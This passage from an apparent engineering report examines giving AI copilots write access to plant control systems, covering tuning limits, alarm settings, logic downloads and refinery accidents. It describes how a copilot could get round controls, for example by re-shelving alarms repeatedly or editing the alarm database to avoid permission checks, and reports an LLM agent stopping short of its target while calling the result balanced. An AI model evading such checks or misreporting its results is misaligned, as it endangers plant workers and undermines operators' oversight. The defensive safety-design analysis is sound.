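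The stability margin is how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable. Engineers often express it as a gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise. They express the tolerance for delay as a phase margin, in degrees of a cycle. A write that doubles the gain lowers the vessel's gain margin from its present 3.9 to 2 and its phase margin from 67° to 44°.

### What output limits can and can't bound

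Output limits still bound the harm from too high a gain. At a very high gain, the controller works like a switch, with the most steam it can give below 85 °C and the least above. Suppose the limits let its output move 10 points either side of 30%, or from 400 to 800 kg/h. At 800 kg/h the liquid would eventually settle 20 °C above the setpoint. The controller cuts the steam as soon as the temperature passes 85 °C, but the liquid takes two minutes to respond. In that time it covers 18% of the 20 °C, so it peaks at 88.6 °C. The general formula is

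swing = K · d · (1 − e^(−θ/τ))

where d is the output movement allowed on that side. Ten points give a swing of 3.6 °C, while 50 points give 18 °C, which from 85 °C goes well past the 98 °C trip. The vessel's steam valve is fully open at 1,500 kg/h, 45 points above normal, so without tighter limits the actual peak would be about 101 °C if the trip didn't act.

The narrow range leaves enough steam for cold feed, although a cold start would take longer. It also keeps even a badly overtuned loop below the high alarm in normal conditions. That loop would still oscillate about eight times an hour, wearing the valve and disturbing other equipment that uses the same steam.

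This protection depends on the controller changing the steam flow in the right direction. With a negative gain, which some controllers accept, the controller sends more steam to a vessel that is already slightly too warm. The output rises to 800 kg/h and stays there, and the liquid heats toward 105 °C until the trip stops it. Output limits also do not help when the gain is far too low, because the output hardly moves and never reaches them.

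### Bounds that suit tuning writes

The simplest bound is a permitted minimum and maximum for each constant on each loop. Engineers also have to check the constants in combination. On the vessel, a gain of 3% per °C is stable with an integral time of 10 minutes, and a gain of 1% per °C is stable with an integral time of 2 minutes, but a gain of 3% per °C with an integral time of 2 minutes is unstable. A check that tests one value at a time would allow that combination.

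A gain of 0.5 to 2 with an integral time of 5 to 20 minutes is a better choice. With the highest gain and shortest integral time, the loop could take 1.7 times more gain before becoming unstable. With the lowest gain and longest integral time, the warm-feed disturbance raises the liquid to 89.4 °C, which is below the alarm.

Where a limit is checked matters as much for tuning as it does for setpoints. In *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor*, Arif and Rahim (2025) gave their AI agents safe ranges for the gains in the prompt, while the control program clipped the motor voltage to ±8 V. The agents stayed within the ranges, but only the voltage limit would have held regardless of what the model wrote.

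A more restrictive option is to let the copilot choose only among engineer-approved sets of tuning constants, perhaps one for normal feed and one for acidic feed. DeltaV's gain scheduler already holds up to three sets and moves smoothly between them as a chosen process value changes, according to Beall. This restriction prevents the copilot from creating an untested combination, but it could still pick the wrong set.

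A guard can also check proposed constants against a process model. Shou and colleagues built such a check for training their models. It rejects gains with the wrong sign, simulates the loop, and applies the Routh–Hurwitz test, which uses the coefficients of the loop's characteristic equation to determine whether the loop is stable. Because the Routh–Hurwitz test requires approximating the dead time, they separately calculate the phase margin with the exact dead time and reject constants that give a margin of zero or less.

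The second calculation is essential on the vessel. With proportional control alone, the approximate test accepts gains up to 5.5, but the true limit is 4.25. The approximate test would pass a gain of 5, which the phase-margin check would reject.

A model check is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the dead time has grown from two minutes to four since engineers measured it, a gain of 2 passes the check but makes the real loop oscillate. The guard should therefore require a generous margin, such as a gain margin of 3, and not just stability.

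Some evidence suggests that such checks help when software does the tuning. *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes an optimiser that adjusted the constants of a servo controller. Without constraints, it reached gains that no longer guaranteed stability, and adding stability limits to the optimisation solved the problem. For setpoints, Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, first ran each of a language model's proposals on a copy of a simulated column to test it against nine constraints. This check corrected 318 harmful proposals. The same approach should work for tuning, provided the copy also simulates disturbances, since a run with a steady feed would miss the fault.

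*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, gives a general condition for stability when a language model sets a controller's parameters. If the loop tolerates small parameter errors and the model's errors stay within a bound, the process also stays within a bound, which grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's updates. Bounding the model's errors is the hard part. A language model has no built-in limit on them, so the permitted parameter ranges have to impose one.

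After a write, the plant needs a way to detect a bad result. Shou and colleagues use measures that would also work for this:

- the number of times the temperature crosses the setpoint, ignoring small deviations
- the size of the second peak relative to the first
- the time between peaks

If successive peaks in the vessel's reading don't shrink, the loop is at or past its stability limit. The oscillation period is about seven minutes, so detection takes at least 15 minutes. A sticking valve can produce a similar pattern, so the alert shouldn't prompt the copilot to retune again. An oscillation detector also won't catch a gain of 0.01.

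A small test step exposes both faults, so operators don't have to wait for a disturbance to find them. After each retuning, an operator could move the setpoint by 1 °C and compare the response with fixed criteria. Shou and colleagues require less than 15% overshoot, settling to within 5% of the setpoint, and a final error below 1%.

If the loop fails the test or starts to oscillate, the control system should automatically restore the last good set of tuning constants. Shedding doesn't do this, because it changes the controller's mode but not its constants. A set should count as good only after it has handled a real disturbance or a test step, and the copilot's account must not be able to overwrite the stored set. Restoring the constants won't help if the process has changed, so the control system should also alert the operator.

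### Language models as tuners

*When control meets large language models* (2026), another survey, separates offline tuning, in which a model proposes constants that people can check in simulation, from in-the-loop tuning, in which the model keeps adjusting a running controller. It says feedback lets in-the-loop tuning converge while keeping the loop stable. That is too optimistic, because feedback shows instability only after it has begun.

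The largest test among the recent studies is entirely simulated. Shou and colleagues created 200 badly tuned loops with dead time, half with one main lag and half with two. Each model received the current tuning constants and measurements of the loop's response, then proposed new constants. If these failed the acceptance criteria, the model received the results and tried again, up to eight times.

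| Model | Acceptable on first try | Acceptable within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 40,000 tuning examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| The same, with further training by reinforcement learning | 94% | 95% |

Failures here include slow loops as well as unstable ones. Even so, a copilot using either of the large general models would mistune many loops if it wrote its first proposal straight to the controller. The untrained small model never recovered from a failure, because it repeated the same constants every time. Of its 31 successes, 25 were copies of examples in the prompt.

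Prompt wording also affected the results. When Shou and colleagues gave DeepSeek examples of aggressive tuning for two of the loops, its tunings overshot by 46% and 17%, and the acceptance test rejected both. The simulations left out measurement noise and valve limits. Shou and colleagues say their results don't establish readiness for a plant and recommend keeping a validation layer.

Arif and Rahim tested an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini on real hardware, a small laboratory servo motor. A control program running 500 times a second drove the motor while the agent read the motor's performance and wrote new gains. One version of the agent followed a step-by-step tuning procedure, and the other relied on its own knowledge. Both reduced the average tracking error. Without the procedure, the agent typically finished in 50 to 80 seconds, but about one run in ten ended with no final gains.

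The results varied between runs on the same motor. With the procedure, the final proportional gain ranged from 0.125 to 0.3375 in the three runs that Arif and Rahim list. Their instructions called for a final error below 0.03 radians, but in one of these runs the agent stopped at about 0.21 and described the response as balanced. A bench motor can tolerate that kind of mistake, but the risk of it in a plant is a reason to have separate software decide whether tuning has succeeded.

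Shou and colleagues also describe a 2026 water-tank experiment in which a language model failed to control the process directly but improved the response under normal conditions when it adjusted a PID controller's gains. When the measurement drifted, the model's adjustments became irregular. A drifting sensor needs repair, and retuning the loop instead can make the problem worse.

Direct control has gone better elsewhere. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig, with results similar to PID control. The method simulates each proposed move first and hands over to a fallback policy or a person if no proposal passes. But setting heater power is equivalent to writing valve positions, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model can choose safe constants for a controller that will run without it.

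### Comparison with automatic tuners

PID controllers with automatic tuning are a simpler alternative to tuning by copilot. They have been sold since the early 1980s, according to the textbook chapter *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*. The chapter also notes that external tuning devices need a lot of information about the controller they are tuning, and the same is true of a copilot.

The older Ziegler–Nichols test raises the controller gain until the loop oscillates steadily. *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* points out that this takes the process to its stability limit. On the vessel, that would mean deliberately running the controller at a gain of 4.25% per °C.

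A relay test gets similar information with less risk. The tuner temporarily replaces the controller with a switch that moves the output a fixed amount up or down whenever the temperature crosses the setpoint. With a change of two points either way, the vessel swings by about 0.7 °C every 7.3 minutes, as the formula for output limits predicts. The tuner estimates the limiting gain as 4d/(πa), where d is the change in output either way and a is the size of the swing. Because this calculation treats the swing as a smooth sine wave, it gives about 3.5% per °C, which is somewhat below the true 4.25 and so errs on the safe side.

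Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, compared relay tuning with language models in simulation. On a single reactor loop, the accumulated error was 0.106 with the relay tuner, 0.162 with the language model and 0.102 with the best setting they found.

Their harder test was a set of four connected tanks, where each of two pumps mainly affects the level that the other would normally control. The score combined tracking error with pump movement, and lower was better:

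| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 |
| Relay tuning, one loop at a time | 28.6 |
| Language model without process information | 29.7 |
| Language model told how the pumps affect the levels | 16.9 |
| The same, refined by a numerical optimiser | 12.0 |
| Constants fitted to one recorded experiment, then refined | 11.1 |

The first two tuning methods did worse than leaving the pumps alone, and the language model without process information drove both pumps to their limits. Checking the stability of each loop separately can miss this kind of interaction, so loops that strongly affect one another need to be checked together or kept off the copilot's list.

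Process information helped the language model a great deal, but Shu and colleagues later found that an example in the prompt contained a hint about the right answer. The best result came from Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, a conventional method that fits the controller's constants to recorded data. It needs one design value. The language model chose a useful value in eight out of ten runs, while a one-line calculation from the same data worked in all ten.

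These results suggest a narrower job for the copilot. It can spot a loop that performs badly, look for a sticking valve or a drifting sensor, and propose a test, while conventional software calculates the constants. One common rule for doing so is SIMC, as given in the presentation *Probably the best tuning rule in the world*:

Kc = τ / (K(τc + θ)) and Ti = the smaller of τ and 4(τc + θ)

Here τc sets how quickly the loop should respond, and the presentation recommends making it equal to the dead time. For the vessel, that gives a gain of 1.25% per °C and an integral time of 10 minutes, close to the present tuning.

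A plant could let the copilot write only τc, within limits, and have the control system calculate the other settings. If τc were limited to between 2 and 8 minutes, the gain would stay between 0.5 and 1.25, the integral time would stay at 10 minutes, and the gain margin would be at least 3. The copilot must not be able to write K, τ or θ, because a wrong process model would make the calculated settings wrong. When these values need updating, an operator should start the test that measures them, because the test deliberately makes the process swing.

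## Alarm and configuration changes

Bad tuning shows on the trend once something disturbs the loop, but a bad alarm setting may never show there because it affects only what happens after a fault.

### Writes that weaken protection without moving the process

Raising the heated vessel's high alarm from 92 to 97 °C cuts the operator's time to respond before the trip from six minutes to one. Two other settings can have a similar effect even if the alarm limit stays at 92 °C.

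The deadband is how far a reading must fall back from the limit before the alarm clears. For temperatures, ISA-18.2, as cited by Siemens, suggests starting with 1% of the measuring range. If the vessel's thermometer covers 0 to 150 °C, that is 1.5 °C, so an alarm that sounds at 92 °C clears at 90.5 °C. With a deadband of 10 °C, it would clear only at 82 °C, which the vessel doesn't fall to in normal operation. Once the operator silenced the alarm, it would stay lit for weeks and wouldn't sound again at the next fault.

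The delay is how long a reading must stay past the limit before the alarm sounds. The suggested starting point for temperatures is 60 seconds, which would leave the operator five of the six minutes. With a ten-minute delay, the trip would happen before the alarm sounded.

Rescaling a transmitter changes how the DCS converts an instrument's signal into a temperature. Many transmitters send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and the DCS has to know which temperatures those two currents stand for. Suppose a copilot changes the range in the DCS from 0–150 °C to 0–140 °C and leaves the transmitter as it was. Every reading is now about 7% low:

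| Value in the DCS | True temperature after the change |
|---|---|
| Normal setpoint, 85 °C | 91.1 °C |
| Highest permitted setpoint, 88 °C | 94.3 °C |
| High alarm, 92 °C | 98.6 °C |

The safety trip uses its own thermometer and still acts at 98 °C, so the high alarm would now sound only after the trip. Rescaling changes the process temperature in this case because the controller uses the reading and adds steam until it shows 85 °C again. If only an alarm used the reading, rescaling would not affect the process.

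A change to a controller's permitted modes can likewise have no effect until something fails. Removing automatic from the temperature controller's list changes nothing while the controller is in remote cascade. If the copilot then crashes and the controller sheds to its next permitted local mode, it goes into manual and the steam demand stays at its last value. Raising the upper setpoint limit from 88 to 110 °C also has no effect until someone enters a bad setpoint above 88 °C.

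### Shelving and permanent changes

ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, separate several ways of keeping an alarm from the operator:

| Method | Typical use on the vessel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | the operator hides an alarm that keeps sounding for no good reason | by itself, after a preset time |
| Suppression by design | control logic hides the low-temperature alarm while the vessel is shut down | when the vessel starts up again |
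| Out of service | maintenance staff switch off the alarm while they replace the thermometer | when they return it to service |
| Permanent change | engineers move the limit or remove the alarm | at the next permanent change |

Shelving is meant to be easy, because an operator with one chattering alarm needs to silence it to hear the others. The shelved alarm returns automatically in case the operator forgets it. According to Siemens, any system that offers shelving must have a display that lists every shelved alarm. Version 9.1 of PCS 7 also lets the operator enter a reason, to meet IEC 62682's requirement that plants can trace a suppression afterwards.

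A copilot could defeat the time limit by shelving the same alarm again whenever it returns. Shelving an alarm for 30 minutes, 48 times a day, has the same effect as a permanent change but avoids the review that a permanent change would get. A plant that lets a copilot shelve alarms should therefore limit renewals too, for example to one per shift unless an operator agrees to more.

Permanent changes go through alarm rationalization, a review of each alarm against the plant's written alarm policy. ISA, which publishes ISA-18.2, divides the work into justification, documentation, prioritization and classification. Reviewers first check whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to act to prevent a definite consequence, and whether another alarm already covers it. If the alarm passes, they record its type, limit, cause, consequence and the operator's action.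 They then set its priority and assign it to a class, which determines requirements such as how often it needs testing. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* describes the usual format as a workshop with one or two experienced operators, a process engineer, a controls engineer and a facilitator.

The results go into a master alarm database. For the vessel's high alarm, the entry might list a stuck steam valve as the cause, closing the hand valve as the action, and five minutes as the time the operator needs. A copilot with only the temperature history can't reconstruct any of this. An alarm may guard against a fault that happens once in ten years, so a history of six years without a activation doesn't show that the alarm is useless.

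Both standards put permanent alarm changes under management of change. IEC 62682 also covers monitoring for unauthorised alarm suppression. It also describes enforcement, in which software compares the control system's alarm settings with the master database and restores any that differ. Enforcement would undo a copilot's unreviewed change to an alarm limit, perhaps within a day.

Siemens recommends copying settings from the alarm database straight into the control system to avoid typing errors. A copilot that can edit the database may therefore need no DCS account to change an alarm, because the next import or enforcement run will make the change. A plant could easily give a copilot write access to the database because it looks like documentation.

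### What one alarm is worth

Engineers can estimate the value of an alarm with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They start with how often a fault occurs and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails to stop it. Suppose a fault overheats the vessel 0.1 times a year, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

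That is one accident in 10,000 years. If a copilot silences the alarm, the operator misses it every time:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

Without the alarm, the vessel trips on average once in ten years instead of once in 100. This tenfold rise in risk doesn't change any trend on any screen. The first visible sign would probably be a safety trip, so the changed setting could go unnoticed for years.

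The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently of the fault and of each other. On the vessel they don't quite, because the controller and the alarm share a thermometer. If a quarter of the faults consist of that thermometer reading low, the controller overheats the liquid and the alarm stays silent in every one of them:

0.025 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.075 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000325 accidents a year

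So the true figure was already more than three times the first estimate before any copilot touched the settings.

Independence matters for shelving as well. If an alarm is shelved at random moments for a total of 30 minutes a week, it is unavailable 0.3% of the time, which by the same arithmetic raises the accident rate by less than 3%. In practice, however, people and programs shelve alarms that are sounding, and an alarm may be sounding because the fault has begun. If a copilot mistakes a real alarm for a nuisance and shelves it for 30 minutes, the vessel can reach its trip point after six minutes.

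### Alarms in three refinery accidents

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The three accidents below show how wrong alarm settings and wrong readings affect operators, although none of them involved an AI.

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid during a start-up. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. One high-level alarm used the transmitter's reading. A backup alarm with its own switch should have sounded when the liquid rose about four inches above the first alarm's set point.

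During the night shift, the level in the tower rose past both alarm points. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. The day shift learned little from it, because operators usually filled the tower that high at start-up. Nobody noticed that the backup alarm had failed to sound, probably because worn parts had jammed it.

The transmitter then showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. Its calibration didn't match the liquid's density at operating temperature, which the CSB linked to outdated instrument data sheets that gave the wrong density. That error misled the operators much as a bad rescaling would, even though every alarm limit was set correctly.

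The tower's layers of protection were also not fully independent. It had a transmitter, two alarms and a sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye. The glass was too dirty to see through, and the CSB attributed the instrument failures to poor maintenance and testing, so a single cause weakened several layers. An earlier safety review had ruled out overfilling, citing the transmitter and its alarm. The disaster had many other causes, including a closed outlet valve, tired operators and budget cuts, so a working backup alarm might not have prevented it.

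The second accident was smaller but more directly linked to an alarm setting. On March 14, 2023, a pump seal failed at a Texas refinery, apparently the Pemex refinery that the CSB's *Incident Reports* lists under that date. About 1,000 pounds of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire, causing more than $1 million in damage. According to the CSB's account, reprinted in *Are Your Critical Alarms Set Correctly?* (2026), low suction pressure had damaged the pump's bearings during a start-up five days earlier. A high-priority vibration alarm sounded on March 11. The critical alarm above it should have sounded on March 12, but someone had programmed it wrongly and it never did.

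The critical alarm might not have saved the pump. The refinery normally switched pumps after a high-priority vibration alarm, but this time it had no spare and kept the damaged one running. The operators had also stopped trusting the vibration alarms after many false ones. The CSB named both the wrong setting and the mistrust as contributing causes, so the accident doesn't clearly support or oppose letting copilots change alarm settings. A copilot with that authority could have introduced the wrong setting, but it could also have restored some trust by reducing false alarms.

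The third accident, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, shows that a formal review can miss a change in what a reading means. A fire there killed two employees on September 20, 2022. The CSB found that a reviewed change earlier that year had unintentionally altered the water-level reading on one drum. Water had previously overflowed into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100%, but after the change it overflowed at 69%. The reviewers hadn't noticed this effect, and the operators didn't know about it. A copilot that proposes a rescaling should therefore have to list every alarm, limit and display that uses the signal, and an engineer should check the list against the control system's own records.

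### What a copilot can do with alarms

Most alarm work suits a copilot with read-only access. It can summarise the active alarms at a shift change, predict which alarm will sound next, group alarms with a common cause, and propose new limits from the plant's history.

A read-only copilot might have helped at Texas City. The night shift left a one-line log entry about filling the unit, and the day operator learned little more. The copilot could have reported that the high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m. More usefully, it could have compared the level reading, which had reached 99%, with the backup alarm's set point of about 78% and pointed out that the backup alarm had not sounded.

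A copilot can also safely propose alarm limits, as long as an engineer enters them. Many plants have a lot of unnecessary alarms for it to find. Siemens describes projects that switch on every alarm the DCS offers, with limits at 10, 20, 80 and 90% of range, whether or not anyone needs them. In many control rooms, more than half of the alarms that stay lit are for motors that aren't running. A copilot could pick out such alarms in minutes, so the workshop could spend its time on the doubtful ones.

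It is harder to establish whether any commercial copilot can write alarm settings by itself. Honeywell's accounts are unclear on whether the agent at Ruwais could. Permissions are a better guide to what a copilot can change than product descriptions. ABB's system, and reportedly DeltaV, group alarm limits with tuning in their default permissions, so a copilot sold only as a tuning assistant can probably change alarm limits too.

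### Which of these writes a limit can bound

An alarm limit is a number, and the control system or a guard can hold it within a range. The upper end of the range follows from the time the operator needs:

highest alarm limit = trip point − heating rate × (response time + alarm delay)

If the worst expected fault heats the vessel by 1 °C a minute, the operator needs five minutes to respond and the alarm has no delay, the highest safe alarm limit is 93 °C. The lowest limit could be 90 °C, which is far enough above the highest setpoint to avoid false alarms. The operator would have enough time to respond at any limit the copilot chose within that range.

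The same check has to cover the delay, because a delay of 60 seconds lowers the highest safe limit to 92 °C. A guard that accepted any limit up to 93 °C and any delay up to 60 seconds would allow a combination that leaves four minutes. The deadband needs its own maximum, small enough for the alarm to clear in normal operation. The vessel's temperature varies by about 1 °C around a setpoint as high as 88 °C, so an alarm at 92 °C should clear at 89 °C or above.

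Other writes in this tier have no safe range because they select an option rather than set a quantity. Examples are enabling or disabling an alarm and choosing which thermometer a controller reads. Alarm priority also belongs here, although it is written as a number, because a priority of 1 on the Foundation Fieldbus controllers described earlier keeps an alarm from the operator altogether. A plant can only allow or forbid an account to make these changes.

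Changing a transmitter's configured range does harm even within a narrow permitted band. Reducing the range from 150 to 147 °C, a change of 2%, makes the liquid 1.7 °C hotter at the normal setpoint and delays the high alarm by nearly two minutes during a fault. The configured range should match the one the transmitter uses, so a guard should compare the two and reject any write that would make them differ.

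The limit parameters are the hardest to bound, because a copilot that can write them can raise the 88 °C limit and then enter a setpoint of 110 °C. An engineer could add a second pair of limits that keeps the first limit between 86 and 89 °C, but if the copilot can write those too, they need a third pair. However many levels the engineer adds, the last one has to be one the copilot cannot write, so it is simpler to block its write access to the first.

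A rule that lets the copilot tighten limits but never loosen them would prevent the move to 110 °C without a second pair of limits, but tightening can also do harm. If a copilot raised the lower setpoint limit from 75 to 84 °C, an operator who needed to cool the vessel quickly could not enter 75 °C. If it lowered the high alarm to 86 °C, the alarm would sound so often that operators would learn to ignore it, as they did with the vibration alarms on the Texas pump. The copilot also could not loosen a limit it had tightened by mistake, so an engineer would have to find and undo each error.

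Changing the setpoint limits, permitted modes, alarm ranges or guard settings must therefore require a permission that the copilot's account lacks. The same applies to the master alarm database if the control system imports from it. The safety trip still works after any write in this tier, provided that the account cannot bypass it, but in the LOPA example, relying on the trip alone makes accidents ten times more frequent.

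### Nine nuisance alarms and a real one

The strongest reason for giving a copilot live authority over alarms is the alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. A common threshold for a flood is ten alarms in ten minutes. At Toledo, the CSB counted 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours before the fire. The day before, the same console had averaged fewer than ten an hour.

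At 6:10 p.m., a high-level alarm warned that liquid was filling a drum meant for fuel gas. An operator radioed the staff outside at 6:17, and in those seven minutes the console had 55 alarms. The drum alarm had high priority and its own colour, but the CSB thinks the number of alarms probably delayed the response. The fire started at 6:46. An assistant that had hidden most of the other alarms might have given the operators several more minutes.

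If nine out of ten alarms that an AI hides are nuisances, the AI may still be no better than chance at identifying them. Suppose a console receives 200 alarms in a shift and 20 of them need action. An AI that hid 100 alarms at random would also be right nine times out of ten, on average, but it would hide about half of the alarms that needed action.

The useful measure is the share of real alarms that the AI hides, h, set against what its help does for the operator. If the operator misses a share m of the alarms that still appear, the total share missed is

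h + (1 − h) m

An imperfect AI alarm filter can reduce missed alarms during a flood even if it increases them on an ordinary day. On a quiet console, where the operator already misses 10% of real alarms, a filter that hides 10% of them raises the share missed to 19% and nearly doubles the accident rate. In a flood, the operator might miss 50% of real alarms without the filter but only 10% of those it lets through. The same filter would then cut the total missed from 50% to 19%. The 50% is an assumption, but events at Toledo suggest that operators do respond late or wrongly during floods.

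This average treats all real alarms alike, and they aren't. Hiding a warning about product quality costs some product, while hiding the vessel's high alarm removes a layer of protection. The plant should keep a list of alarms that no AI can hide, starting with every alarm that its LOPA counts on. For the others, three limits reduce the cost of the tenth case:

- The AI moves an alarm to a second list that the operator can open, and never deletes it.
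- The alarm returns by itself after a few minutes.
- It returns at once if the reading gets worse, for example by another 1 °C.

Asking an operator to approve each alarm suppression would help less than it seems to. During an alarm flood the operator has no time to check the copilot's suggestions, and after a series of good ones may approve the next without checking it.

Conventional methods can also do much of this work without giving an AI live authority. Siemens cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities, in which delays and other setting changes cut alarms by 45 to 90%. Control logic can detect that a distillation column has crashed and show only the alarms engineers chose in advance for that state. A copilot can help draft those settings, and engineers can test them before use. According to the CSB, the new owner at Toledo has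 since revised its alarm policy and now reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

If a plant still wants an AI to filter alarms live, it should first test the filter on recorded alarm floods in which experienced operators have marked the alarms that needed action. Months of good results on quiet days are little evidence of how the filter would perform on a day like September 20, when the console averaged 254 alarms an hour.

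## Control-logic downloads

A control-logic download replaces the controller's program, whereas a new alarm limit or tuning constant changes only a value that the program reads. A download can therefore change which values the heated vessel's controller reads and what it does with them. Loading a program can also disturb the process, even if the program is correct.

### From the engineering station to the controller

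Suppose an engineer wants operators to get a message whenever the agitator interlock shuts the vessel's steam valve. The new logic reaches the plant in five steps:

1. The engineer edits the program in a project file at the engineering station.
2. Software compiles the edited program into code that the controller can run. This finds misspelled names and mismatched data types, but not a rule that is wrong for the vessel.
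3. The engineering station transfers the code to the controller, which usually stores it apart from the running program.
4. The controller gives every variable in the new program a starting value, either its present value or one from the project file.
5. The controller switches to the new program, between two scans or after a stop. A scan is one pass through the program, in which the controller reads its inputs, calculates and sets its outputs.

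According to Dicaire, in the forum thread *Cold Restart*, when an engineer changes only the high alarm limit of a DeltaV module and downloads it, the controller still builds a new copy of the module, carries the running values across and then switches to the new copy. An account given download rights just to change alarm limits this way can probably load other logic too.

### Full downloads and online changes

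A full download loads the whole program. An online change loads only the parts that differ, while the controller keeps running.

| | Full download | Online change |
|---|---|---|
| Does control stop? | on many controllers, yes | no |
| Setpoints, timers and running totals | often return to the values in the project file | normally keep their present values |
| Typical fault at switchover | the process jumps because a value has reset | the new logic starts from values that don't suit it |
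| After a power failure | the controller normally restarts with the new program | it may restart with an older one |

Rockwell's controllers have to leave run mode before a full download, according to Rockwell Automation's *Examples of download process warning messages*, and a key left in the run position blocks the download. While the controller is stopped, nothing regulates the vessel's temperature, and the steam valve goes to the position engineers chose for that state.

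If the stop is short, the reset values matter more than the stop. On PCS 7, setpoints and gains that operators have changed exist only in the controller until an engineer reads them back into the project. If nobody has done so and the project still holds the 80 °C setpoint from the vessel's first week, a full download immediately cuts the steam demand by 100 kg/h, and the vessel settles 5 °C too cool.

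A restart may also reset the integral term to zero. The steam demand then falls from 600 kg/h to zero, although the setpoint is still 85 °C. The liquid cools to about 66 °C and takes more than half an hour to recover. Timers can reset too. If a batch has spent 35 of its 40 minutes at 87 °C when the timer restarts, it will spend 75 minutes at that temperature in total. All three problems can occur even if the new program has no errors.

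An online change avoids most of these jumps but has its own risks. CODESYS is programming software that many controller makers use, and its manual page *Command* warns that an online change can damage the plant or injure or kill people. The change skips start-up routines, such as moving a machine to a known position, so the new code may not work as intended. Beckhoff's *Command Online Change* and Schneider Electric's *Online Change* carry similar warnings.

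If an engineer shortens the vessel's hold from 40 to 30 minutes by editing the variable's initial value, the controller may still use 40 after an online change, because the variable already existed and kept its value. An engineer can mark a variable so that it resets to its initial value at every online change. But CODESYS handles minor edits with a "fast" online change, which ignores the mark.

Renaming a variable has the opposite effect, because the controller treats the new name as a new variable. CODESYS recommends renaming as a workaround for edits that would otherwise need a full download, such as changing the type of a timer. A copilot that tidies variable names, as language models often do, could therefore reset a setpoint without changing any rule in the program.

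Some faults appear only later. A user in the forum thread *Codesys Download/Online Edit Boot Application* warns that after a power failure the controller reverts to the last full download, unless an engineer has selected an option to save online changes too. If an engineer restored the agitator interlock by an online change in March, a power cut in October could remove it again. Dicaire says a failed download on DeltaV can also leave the controller running the old module while the stored copy differs.

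Downloads that affect inputs and outputs (I/O) also need care. Precilla asked in *DeltaV* which downloads were safe. Another user had found that I/O downloads cause one cycle of bad-quality data, and made it a rule not to download unless necessary.

### Why a numeric limit can't bound a program

Here are the vessel's setpoint limit and agitator interlock before and after a bad download. They are written in Structured Text, one of the languages in IEC 61131-3, the international standard for controller programming.

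```
(* old program *)
setpoint        := LIMIT(low_limit, requested_setpoint, high_limit);
steam_permitted := agitator_running;

(* new program *)
setpoint        := requested_setpoint;
steam_permitted := TRUE;
```

The download replaces the limits along with the rest of the logic. The operator's screen may still show a high limit of 88 °C afterwards, because the value still exists even though no line of the program uses it. New logic could also bypass the setpoint and open the steam valve directly.

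A guard can't easily check a program the way it checks a setpoint. Setpoints have an order, so if 87 and 88 °C are both safe for the vessel, 87.5 °C is too. Programs have no such order, and replacing a single AND with OR can turn "open the steam valve if the agitator is running and the level is high enough" into a rule that needs only one of the two conditions. A limit on the number of changed lines would allow that edit but block a harmless tidying of fifty comments.

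A plant can still limit which controllers the copilot can download logic to. If the copilot can download only to the vessel's controller, it can't reprogram any other controller, but this restriction doesn't limit what the new logic can make the vessel do.

Harmful control logic has already caused physical damage. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, altered controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and destroyed centrifuges.

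### Protection outside the downloaded program

The argument against numeric limits applies only to limits inside the program. Four kinds of protection can remain in place after a download, though each covers less than the logic it must substitute for.

The safety system still shuts off the steam at 98 °C, but relying on it alone makes an accident more likely. If one bad download a year removed the alarm and drove the vessel to its trip, the earlier estimate of 0.0001 accidents a year would rise to 1 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.01. The trip also protects only against the hazard it measures. With the agitator stopped, steam heats the liquid unevenly, and the safety thermometer may sit in a cool part.

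Where one platform handles both process control and safety, as Siemens advertised for version 7 of PCS 7, engineers need to check that the account used to load ordinary logic can't also load safety logic.

Mechanical protection can't be reprogrammed. Suppose a metal stop keeps the steam valve from opening beyond 48%, where the steam flow is 720 kg/h. With normal feed, the liquid then reaches at most 97 °C, 1 °C below the trip temperature. The stop still allows enough steam for feed at 15 °C. It doesn't protect against unusually warm feed or a rise in steam pressure, and it can't detect whether the agitator is turning.

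A limit in another controller can do more, because a second controller running the steam flow loop can cap the flow at 720 kg/h and correct for changes in steam pressure. With a wire from the agitator, it can also enforce the interlock. This is probably the best of the four options for plants that want to let software reprogram a controller, but it works only if the copilot isn't permitted to download to both controllers.

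Protected library blocks are the weakest protection. A plant can put the setpoint limit and the interlock into a block that engineers can use but the copilot can't edit. New logic can still leave the block out, ignore its output or feed it a constant in place of the agitator signal. The plant therefore needs a separate check that every path to the steam valve still goes through the block, with the right signals connected.

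### How often language models get control code right

If limits can't contain a bad program, it matters how often a copilot writes one. Three 2026 studies ran AI-written Structured Text or checked it with software.

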